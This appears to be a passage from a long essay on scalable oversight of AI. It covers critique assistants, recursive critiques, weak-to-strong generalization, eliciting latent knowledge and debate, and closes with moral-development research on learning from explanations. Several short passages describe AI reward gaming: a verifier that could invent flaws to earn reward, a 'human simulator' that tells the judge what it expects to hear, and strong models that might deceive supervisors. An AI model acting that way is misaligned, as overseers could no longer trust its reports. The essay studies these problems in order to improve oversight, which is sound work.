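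Using different models as assistants helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A system trained on such assistants' approval can learn to make the mistakes they all miss.

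### Judges who each see one step

Factored evaluation splits an evaluation among people who each see only one piece. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues at Ought (2020), a research organisation, as a warning about this method. In the experiments, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine each step. Each judge then saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and one weak step was enough to reject the claim.

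The procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so *a* was 42% and *f* was 4%. It was cautious, and it judged better than people who saw only the claim, whose judgements were no better than chance. But the researchers chose the cut-offs for combining the judgements after seeing the results, and other cut-offs lowered overall accuracy from 69% to as little as 55%. They also couldn't show that two-layer arguments worked better than one-layer arguments, which matters because recursion is supposed to help by adding layers. Wei Dai, commenting on Owain Evans's forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), thought the results inconclusive and could find no later ones.

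Some of the individual mistakes are more useful than the scores. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims included that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the missing link between the politics and the excitement. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation showed that the link was missing.

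In another case, the reviewer praised a film by describing how its heroine puts up with one small indignity after another. The paragraph as a whole was favorable, but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, so it was hard to show judges who saw only short quotations that the reviewer liked the film.

### Assistants that point out flaws

Assistants can also help a judge who sees everything. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts, a job much like the critic's in a debate. People who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, in about the same time. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, assisted people found the flaw 45% of the time and unassisted people 27% of the time. The assisted group's criticisms were about as likely to be valid as the unassisted group's.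 The models are now very old and the summaries were not hard to evaluate, so the study shows only that criticism can direct a capable judge's attention.

The same study found that models were better at detecting bad summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them, and the gap did not close in larger models. Saunders and colleagues suspect that their models detected flaws they did not describe. They also suggest that a model might instead recognise the style of a careless writer and mark the summary down without having found any flaw. Such an assistant could warn the judge that the summary is probably bad, but it would have no reasons to pass on.

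In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker rate 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the average person 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while majority votes among people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

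The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance for the human raters. Raters relied too much on the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence when these were shown. They used its help with better judgement when they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The assistant was therefore most useful when it supplied evidence and left the conclusion to the judge. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance made their judgements worse.

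### Critiques of critiques

If people can't evaluate an answer, perhaps they can evaluate a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 exam questions. (The lead author is not the Wen of the RLHF study.) Some participants answered a question, and others saw two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. Participants at the next level saw two answers and two critiques, and did the same.

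On a set of school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for first answers to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% at the third level of critique. Part of this gain comes from the extra work behind each verdict. A critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five pieces of work in total. The last column below shows the best result from a majority vote among answers or among critiques, using the same amount of work.

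| Questions | First answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Best vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

The second level of critique beat voting by four points in mathematics and by less than two everywhere else. In a set of 64 questions, one question is worth 1.6 points. The third level beat voting by about four points in English reading, but by less than three in mathematics. Criticising critiques was therefore at least as good as voting, but there was little sign of a large advantage.

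The more important test had people judge AI output on questions that they found harder than the AI did.

| Questions and AI model | AI's first answers | People unaided | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
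| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did far better with AI answers than alone, and somewhat better than the AI's first answers. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in one. Each change amounts to only a few questions, so the results don't prove that deeper critiques hurt, but they don't support adding more levels either. The researchers had also removed questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, which excluded cases where all its answers agree on a mistake. Those cases are the hardest for a judge who depends on the AI's answers.

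Most of the gains disappeared when models judged their own critiques. Qwen2.5-14B picked the right answer 55.5% of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, and recovered the right answer only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

Training can improve on this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to write proofs and another, the verifier, to find their flaws and score them. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier was at first rewarded for matching their scores. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, the researchers trained a third model on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, to check whether the flaws were real. That model's average rating of the reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1.

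In the last two rounds of training, the models did all the labelling. A proof counted as correct if repeated attempts to find a flaw turned up none that the third model confirmed. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and experts confirmed that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The recursion worked, at least in a field where flaws are fairly definite, but by the end the assistants were doing the judge's job instead of helping with it.

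### Nobody has read the whole report

Suppose all ten checks on the bus report find no errors. Some assistants have compared passages, others have redone sums, and the official has read the results. Hardwig's physicists were in a similar position, but each of them understood some part of the work, whereas the official may know only that the sources are genuine, the sums are right and the argument is valid. The same is true of any good report, so knowing it does not tell the official why the city should buy electric buses.

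The official would have more of the reasons if the assistants instead checked the report's main claims, which are that electric buses cost more to buy, that they save a certain amount on fuel each year, and that the savings exceed the extra cost within nine years. The official could see how these claims support the recommendation and would rely on the assistants only to confirm that each is true, just as the juror relied on a technician to vouch for the security video. The more of these claims the official looked into, the more of the underlying reasons they would have. Leike and colleagues expect judges to look into fewer claims as tasks get harder and to leave more of the details to systems they have come to trust.

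An assistant can often help the judge verify steps that premise 3 of the verification argument assumes the judge cannot verify, much as a good critic does in a debate. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that someone who could never certify a 50-page proof can often check one alleged error in it. So an assisted judge may be able to verify any step that someone points to, without verifying all of them. That can be enough for a judge who is short of time to follow the main links in an argument and so to have its reasons.

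Recursive reward modelling does much less for a judge who lacks the concepts. The judge has to train the first assistant on a task he can evaluate alone, and every later assistant depends on that first one. Liam Price could have trained an assistant to check whether the proof's references exist, but not one to explain its central formula, because he could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. An assistant that someone else had trained could teach him the number theory first, but then his capacity would no longer be fixed, and the argument would fail at premise 4 instead.

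## Weak-to-strong supervision: training without passing reasons to the judge

Weak-to-strong supervision trains the stronger system on the verdicts a judge can already give, including the mistaken ones, whereas debate and recursive reward modelling try to improve the judge's verdicts.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human judge. The experiment has three steps:

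1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on true labels, then have it label questions it has not seen. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have with the true labels gets 1. PGR doesn't reflect the size of the gap, so a student that gains one point out of a possible two also gets 0.5.

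### The original results

All the models were from the GPT-4 family. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used about ten million times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

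The third task was reward modelling, using people's preferences between chatbot replies. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result matters most for oversight because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work badly on systems far beyond human ability.

They could raise these figures, though no single method worked on all three tasks. On the language questions, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they improved the results by training a series of ever larger models, each on the labels of the one before. In reward modelling, they raised PGR to between 30% and 40% by first training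 the student on the chatbot conversations without any preference labels, and then stopping the main training at the best point, which they needed the true labels to find.

### Why a student can beat its labels

Burns and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained student can already do the task, and that the labels only indicate which of its abilities the developers want it to use. Similarly, a fluent French speaker might be shown 500 sentences that a beginner has marked right or wrong, a quarter of them incorrectly. The speaker would soon see that the marks are about grammar, and could then mark new sentences much better than the beginner.

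There is good evidence that students often know the answers before training. In one experiment in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the supervisor scored 43.1% on multiple-choice tests, while the student scored 73.8% before training and 81.2% after training on true labels. By the formula above, the untrained student had already "recovered" 81% of the gap. So a high PGR is weak evidence that the supervision did much, unless the researchers also report the student's untrained score.

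Three theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain the effect, each in a heavily simplified setting. In Yao, Wang and colleagues' *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the right answer depends on a single hidden direction in the data. The inputs vary more along a related direction than along others, and pre-training can find that related direction. The supervisor uses a direction that is wrong but correlated with the true one. A student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from true labels, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the right one.

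A pre-trained student starts closer. Let *r* be its distance from the truth, *μ* a constant for how steeply the error grows with distance, and *φ* the most that the supervisor's mistakes can distort a training step. Near the truth, the pull of training in the right direction is at least

*μr*² − *φr*,

which is positive as long as *r* is greater than *φ*/*μ*. The student is therefore sure to improve until it gets about that close, and after that the supervisor's mistakes can stop it. For three example functions, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, although in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of snapshots that developers had saved while pre-training two families of real language models. Early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sudden change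 in between.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) comes closer to the idea that labels pick out knowledge the student already has. It studies small two-layer networks that learn a reward made up of separate parts, one for each task. Pre-training narrows the feature the student needs to a small region of its representation, but doesn't identify the feature. The number of labeled examples needed to find it depends on the size of that region, not on the size of the whole input. The proof requires a supervisor that is already nearly right, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will locate the feature more accurately than the supervisor does. The result therefore explains how labels can pick out a feature efficiently, but says much less about how the student overtakes its supervisor.

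A student can also outperform its supervisor without any pre-training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a supervisor and a student that use the same kind of linear regression with the same capacity. The student does better than the supervisor if the number of labels falls in a middle range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the supervisor, including its noise. In the middle range, it has too little data to copy the supervisor fully, and what it fails to copy can be mostly noise. Their result holds for linear models, and they cite a 2025 study of language models in which too many labels also eliminated the student's advantage.

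The two explanations differ in how much a judge can gain from the student. Filtering out noise can make the student a more reliable version of the judge, but only a student with knowledge of its own can be right about matters on which the judge had nothing useful to say.

### When the student copies the mistakes

Training rewards the student for agreeing with the weak supervisor's labels, so with unlimited data it should learn to reproduce them exactly, which would give a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw the student start to do this even with limited data. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points to the PGR.

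The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must give the same wrong answer as the supervisor on at least 10% of the questions.

A student copies systematic mistakes more readily than random ones. The fluent speaker can't predict the French beginner's errors if they are random, and so ignores them. But if the beginner marks every sentence over twenty words as wrong, the speaker may conclude that the marks depend partly on length. Human judges' errors are often systematic, such as preferring answers that match their own beliefs.

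It is unsettled whether more capable students copy more or fewer of their supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but Shi, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, argue that strong models overfit to wrong labels because they can fit whatever they are given. Theory also gives some reason for caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the supervisor's accuracy, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and training for too long on its labels. In the regression settings of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth no matter how much data it gets.

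### Choosing supervisors and labels

If a student copies only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn by a linear rule, using squared error. In the simplest case, each supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it can't represent.

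Suppose the student can represent the truth. Supervisor A has an average squared error of 5, of which the student can represent 1. Supervisor B has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent. The student ends up with an error of 1 if it learns from A and 3 if it learns from B, although B is the better judge. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found a similar but small effect in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. One combination of supervisors was right 71.9% of the time and another 71.4%, but the less accurate combination produced a slightly better student.

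No amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor to choose. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students. The student trained by the first supervisor does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some true labels, which someone must be able to supply. The number needed may be small, because it depends mainly on how many supervisors there are to choose between, not on how complex the student is.

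Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose among labels instead of supervisors. They train a small network, which they call a trust function, to read the supervisor's internal state as it finishes an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. The student then learns only from the labels with the highest estimates. In multiple-choice tests with a supervisor that was right about half the time, 98% of the labels they kept were correct.

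| Supervisor's score | Student, untrained | Trained on random weak labels | Trained on trusted weak labels | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.1% (multiple choice) | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| 52.6% (multiple choice) | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 4.3% (competition mathematics) | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |

These students did almost as well as they would have with the true labels. However, the trust function was trained on questions with known answers. It worked on new questions of the same format, but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. The method could therefore help a human judge on questions that resemble ones already settled. But it also relies on reading the supervisor's internal state, and nobody can read a person's in the same way.

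*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model identify the questions on which it needs weak labels, and developers omit the labels for the rest. The paper warns that this method might not be robust if strong models deceive their supervisors.

### What comes back to the judge

In weak-to-strong training, the judge gives the system labels, whereas in a debate the systems give the judge arguments. A judge who labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions gives the system at most 10,000 bits of information and gets none in return. The judge can then ask the system new questions, but the system has only learned to answer yes or no, so the judge gets none of the reasons. Weak-to-strong supervision is compatible with every premise of the verification argument. Its aim is to get right answers from the system even if the argument's conclusion is true.

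The training also doesn't assure the judge that the system's answers are right. Suppose a judge knows that 60% of their own answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are right, and the trained system disagrees with them on 25% of the questions. The system's accuracy is 85% if it is right every time they disagree, and 35% if the judge is. The judge can't tell from what they have seen where in that range it falls.

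Some theories would let the judge work out the answer from the disagreement alone, if the judge knew that their assumptions held for this system and these questions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, proves that under certain assumptions the student is better than its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Li and Cai's two identical-looking situations show how hard it is to establish that such assumptions hold without true labels.

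A judge can instead get assurance from experiments on many questions with known answers. If students trained in this way nearly always beat their supervisors, that is evidence that the next student will too. But this evidence, like an expert's track record, doesn't cover questions that no expert can grade. Nobody can calculate the PGR for those questions, because training a ceiling model requires true labels.

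### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose an official trains a system to judge whether cost figures in reports are genuine, using 1,000 figures that the official has labeled. Fifty of the labels are wrong because the official missed forged invoices that the system can detect. If the system learns to report whether the figures are genuine, it matches 950 of the labels, but it would match all 1,000 by learning to predict the official's labels, so training favors predicting the official's labels.

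The official could ask a forensic accountant to find and remove the fifty bad cases. Both ways of answering would then match all 950 remaining labels, so the data would not favor the honest one. They would give different answers only on future forged invoices that the official can't recognise, where the official most needs the truth.

Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to get a system far more capable than people to report the information it has, even under worst-case assumptions about how it works. They call a system that predicts the judge's answer a human simulator. This failure differs from ignorance because the system has the right answer but was trained to give another.

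Burns and colleagues found that their larger students copied fewer mistakes, which is mildly encouraging on this point. But they warn that their set-up probably makes the problem look easier than it is. Their students had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas systems trained on human writing get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say. The pre-training text also probably contained many of the test questions, or similar ones, with answers, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out.

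One of their experiments measured knowledge inside the student more directly, by using true labels to fit a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to its internal activity. Averaged over a group of language tasks, the probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. So training on flawed weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the student's internal activity, though the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's. But the researchers needed true labels to fit the probe.

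If someone solved the problem, the judge would get honest answers, including to follow-up questions such as whether an invoice was forged. An official who lacked only that fact would learn the missing reason from the answer. A judge who lacked the relevant concepts would get an honest verdict but still not see why it was right. Both would also need a reason to believe the system was honest, because a human simulator gives the same answers as an honest system on everything the judge can check.

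### Adding explanation or debate

Since weak-to-strong supervision leaves the judge no stronger, several researchers have tried to combine it with methods that help the judge. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), Jan Leike proposed breaking tasks into small parts that people can supervise, and using reward models trained by weak-to-strong methods in the process. Experiments so far have tried a simpler method, in which the stronger model helps the weaker model before the weaker model writes its labels, and the student then trains on those labels.

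Sang and colleagues did this with science questions. Their judge was a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters wrote background notes for it on each question. The judge's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the accuracy of a student trained on the judge's labels rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. The student gained much less than the judge, perhaps because it was built on the same 7-billion-parameter model that had written the notes and so already had the knowledge.

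When two copies of the larger model debated each question instead, the judge and the student both did slightly worse than when the judge worked alone, at 66.7% and 82.2%. One question asked what organic chemistry studies, with "hydrogen" as the proposed answer. The judge correctly rejected this on its own, but accepted it after one debater pointed out that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms and the other explained that organic chemistry is about compounds containing carbon. Sang and colleagues think the long, conflicting text was too much for such a small model. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped once the judge was above a certain capability.

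Debate did better with a more capable judge. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter one as both debaters and student. They trained four copies of the supervisor on true labels, each with its own set of debates to read alongside the questions. The student then trained on the average of the four copies' verdicts, without seeing the debates.

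| Questions | Supervisor | Student, plain labels | Student, labels made with debates | Ceiling | PGR, plain → with debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 76% |
| Yes-or-no reading (BoolQ) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
| Common sense (CosmosQA) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| Chatbot preferences (AnthropicHH) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

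The rise in PGR looks large because the gaps were tiny, and accuracy rose by only about one point or less. In the last row, even the ceiling model was barely better than chance, so the doubling of PGR there means very little. Most of the gain also depended on using four sets of debates. With a single supervisor reading a single debate, the science student scored 91.7%, hardly more than without debate. When consultancy replaced debate and the answer was assigned at random, it scored 91.5%.

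In both studies, the stronger model gave the judge notes or arguments, which slightly improved the judge's labels. The training that followed still went one way, from those labels to the stronger model, so the judge's understanding mattered only as far as it affected the labels. Lang and colleagues' supervisors had also learned from true labels how to use the debates, which a human judge couldn't do on questions that nobody can answer.

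*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) proposes training the student to write explanations as well as match the supervisor's labels. A judge would score these explanations against the weaker model's. (The printed formula would minimise that score, presumably by mistake.) The paper doesn't measure what the explanations add. Training this way would at least teach the student to produce something for the judge to read. But the human simulator problem would then apply to explanations as well as answers, because the student is rewarded for whatever explanation the judge prefers, and a judge who can't follow the right one may well prefer another.

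## The claim that explanations must match the learner's level

A judge who lacks the concepts behind an answer would have to learn them first. Developmental psychologists have studied how much people can learn from one explanation, and many have concluded that it is very little. According to the level-matching claim, learners can take in only explanations at or just above their present level of reasoning. If so, even a very careful explanation could not give a much weaker judge a stronger system's reasons all at once. Premise 4 of the verification argument, that the judge's capacity is fixed, would then be nearly true during any single review.

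### Stages and zones

The claim goes back to Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who described four stages in children's thinking. Infants know the world through their senses and movements. From about the age of two, children use words and mental images, but many will say there is more water after someone pours it from a wide glass into a narrow one. From about seven, they see that the amount hasn't changed, and they can reason logically about objects in front of them. At eleven or twelve, they start to reason about hypothetical cases and abstract statements. Piaget thought children go through these stages in a fixed order and build each one by reorganising the one before, so a teacher cannot simply give them a later stage.

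Piaget also studied moral judgement. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, finds a simpler pattern in this work, with two stages and a change at about ten or eleven. Younger children treat rules as fixed and judge acts mainly by their consequences. Older children think people can change rules by agreement, and judge acts by the intentions behind them. A young child may therefore think it naughtier to break fifteen cups by accident than to break one while stealing jam.

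From 1958 the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work to adolescents and adults and arrived at six stages. The table follows the description in *A test of the effects of reinforcement and cognitive conflict* (Doornink, 1972).

| Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | It avoids punishment |
| 2. Instrumental hedonism | It satisfies one's own needs, sometimes through an exchange of favors |
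| 3. "Good boy" morality | It is well meant and wins other people's approval |
| 4. Maintaining authority | It fulfils a duty and upholds the social order |
| 5. Social contract | It keeps to a rational agreement with society |
| 6. Principles | It follows self-chosen abstract principles, such as equal human rights |

Kohlberg placed people on this scale by asking them about dilemmas. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife. The druggist charges ten times what the drug costs to make and will neither lower the price nor wait for the money, so Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that, and scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts. Someone at Stage 2 might say that Heinz was wrong to steal because saving his wife would do him no good if he then spent years in prison. Someone at Stage 4 might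 give the same verdict for a different reason, that nobody could rely on the law if people broke it whenever they were desperate.

If the Stage 2 speaker repeats the Stage 4 argument as "he'll get caught", the speaker has turned an argument about society into one about Heinz's own interests. Kohlberg's colleagues looked for this sort of distortion when they tested whether people could follow reasoning above their own stage.

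The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, thought that psychologists should measure what learners can do with help as well as what they can do alone. His zone of proximal development is the distance between the hardest problems a child can solve alone and the hardest the child can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. In an example from *Mind in Society*, a collection published in English in 1978, two children working alone on an ordinary test both perform like an average eight-year-old. With help, one can solve problems meant for nine-year-olds and the other can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, so the second child is ready for much harder lessons.

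Vygotsky's limit is looser than a rule of one stage at a time because it varies with the child and the helper. It is also harder to disprove, since one can say afterward that a successful lesson fell inside the learner's zone and a failed one fell outside it. The idea can be tested only if someone measures the zone before the lesson.

### Three claims in one

By the 1970s, many educators believed that a moral discussion succeeds only if its leader presents reasoning one stage above the group's. Berkowitz (1981), in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, calls this the "+1 convention". It combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

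- The comprehension claim: learners cannot comprehend reasoning more than one stage above their own.
- The preference claim: learners prefer the highest reasoning they can comprehend.
- The growth claim: learners advance only through reasoning one stage above their own.

A person might understand an argument without starting to reason that way, or might advance after hearing an argument they only half understood. The comprehension claim matters most for a judge, because a judge must understand the reasons to have them. The preference claim is about which arguments a judge will approve, and the growth claim is about how a judge could become more capable.

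### Whether growth needs reasoning one stage up

The growth claim rests largely on an experiment that Elliot Turiel published in 1966. Turiel interviewed about forty boys aged twelve and thirteen to find each boy's main stage. The boys then acted out dilemmas in which they asked for advice and heard arguments on both sides. Depending on the group, the arguments were one stage below the boy's own, one stage above or two stages above. A control group heard no arguments.

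When Turiel retested the boys, those who had heard reasoning one stage above their own had changed the most. Doornink points out that the retest reused stories from the first interview, so the boys may have changed their answers to those stories without reasoning differently in general.

More seriously, Berkowitz found that the boys had barely advanced at all. The control group's scores fell, and Turiel subtracted the control group's change from the other groups' results. If a control group drops by five points and another group stays where it was, this subtraction gives a "gain" of five points although nobody reasons better. Turiel himself later criticised the study. A larger effect from a single session would have been surprising, since moral reasoning normally develops over years.

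Later experiments did not settle the matter. Tracy and Cross (1973) found that people advanced after hearing reasoning one stage above their own, but they tested no other level, so their result can't show that one stage up works better than other levels. Keasey gave people an opinion contrary to their own, either with no reasons, with reasons at their own stage, or with reasons one stage above it. According to Doornink's account of a 1971 report, all three groups improved more than a control group, and the level of the reasons made no difference. Berkowitz, citing a 1973 publication by Keasey, adds that reasons one stage up had an advantage a day later, but that it was gone after two weeks.

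Lawrence Walker reported the most direct test in *The Sequentiality of Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1982). Walker exposed some children to reasoning one stage above their own and others to reasoning two stages above. Both groups advanced, and the children who heard the higher reasoning moved up only one stage. The result supports Kohlberg's view that people go through the stages in order, but it contradicts the growth claim, because reasoning two stages up also helped.

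Berkowitz, Gibbs and Broughton had meanwhile found signs that the best distance between a learner and a partner is much less than a stage. They paired undergraduates to discuss moral dilemmas five times over about two months, with no experimenter present. By then, researchers could score a person's minor stage as well as the main one, so someone who reasoned purely at Stage 3 was a third of a stage below someone who reasoned mostly at Stage 3 but at least 20% of the time at Stage 4. Students whose partner was a third of a stage above them developed more than students whose partner was at the same stage or two-thirds of a stage to a full stage above, and more than students who had no discussions. The researchers attributed this to such partners sharing most of their reasoning while still having something new to offer each other. Only one of the 82 undergraduates reasoned above Stage 4, so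 the finding covers a short stretch of Kohlberg's scale.

Teachers who supposedly used the +1 method mostly did something else. Berkowitz read published transcripts of classes, including some led by Moshe Blatt, who had worked with Kohlberg. Blatt pointed out contradictions, exaggerated students' views and raised awkward considerations, but hardly ever gave an argument that anyone could score as one stage up. Middle-class children in that project gained almost as much from discussions without a leader. In another project, Colby and colleagues (1977) found more progress in classes with students at different stages. Those students may well have heard higher reasoning from each other. The evidence therefore fits the idea that hearing somewhat better reasoning helps, but not the idea that the reasoning must be exactly one stage up or come from a teacher.

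### Preferring what one does not understand

James Rest tried to explain Turiel's result by studying what people understand and what they prefer. In a 1969 study with Turiel and Kohlberg, he gave fifth- and eighth-grade pupils advice on dilemmas, written at stages below and above their own. The pupils preferred the advice above their stage to the advice below it, but found it harder to understand. In a 1973 follow-up, Rest asked 47 adolescents to rank statements from all six stages and put them into their own words, and he used these restatements to test comprehension.

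Berkowitz went back to the studies and found that they supported neither of the two findings textbooks attributed to them: that people comprehend reasoning up to one stage above their own, and that they prefer the highest stage they can comprehend.

People typically preferred the highest-stage reasoning they were shown. In the 1973 study this was Stage 6, which was far beyond what most of them could restate, so the preference claim is wrong about the role of comprehension. Moran and Joniak (1979) found that elaborate wording accounted for much of the preference. When they rewrote the lower-stage statements in more complicated language, people preferred those to the higher-stage ones.

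Wording is probably not the whole explanation. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, cite a 1984 study by Walker, de Vries and Bichard in which the pattern of stages remained after controlling for the difficulty of the language. They also think that Rest's own ranking test gave no clear result, no doubt because the sample was so small. So it is uncertain how strongly people prefer higher reasoning when its style is no more impressive. But none of these studies shows that people stop preferring higher reasoning once they no longer understand it. Moran and Joniak's result is unwelcome to anyone who relies on a judge's approval, because complicated sentences seem to impress people much as smooth replies impress Goldman's novice.

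### How far up people can follow

Rest's comprehension results were also less tidy than the textbooks suggested. Half of the adolescents understood the statements one stage above their own almost perfectly, and the other half did not understand them at all. The best predictor of comprehension was the highest stage a person had used in the first interview, not the stage they used most. Among people who had already used a substantial amount of reasoning above their main stage, 84% understood statements above that stage, compared with 30% of the rest. Both percentages come from small groups, since the study had 47 people in all, but the gap is large.

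People who understand arguments "one stage above" their own may already make such arguments. Suppose someone gives Stage 3 reasons 60% of the time and Stage 4 reasons 25% of the time. Researchers would label that person Stage 3 and count their grasp of a Stage 4 argument as comprehension one stage up. For people like this, the extra stage comes from the label, which records only their most common stage. Rest's data fit a stricter rule, that people comprehend the kinds of reasoning they already partly produce.

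That rule has exceptions, and it would be hard to see how anyone learned from an explanation if it didn't. Of the people who showed no substantial higher reasoning, 30% could still restate it. The tests may also have missed some understanding. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues argue in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999) that producing a line of reasoning is harder than recognising it, just as recalling an old telephone number is harder than picking it out of a list of five. They cite research in which experts could not explain how they had solved problems in their own field. So someone may follow an argument without being able to put it into their own words. Rest told Berkowitz that he would no longer measure comprehension as he had in his studies.

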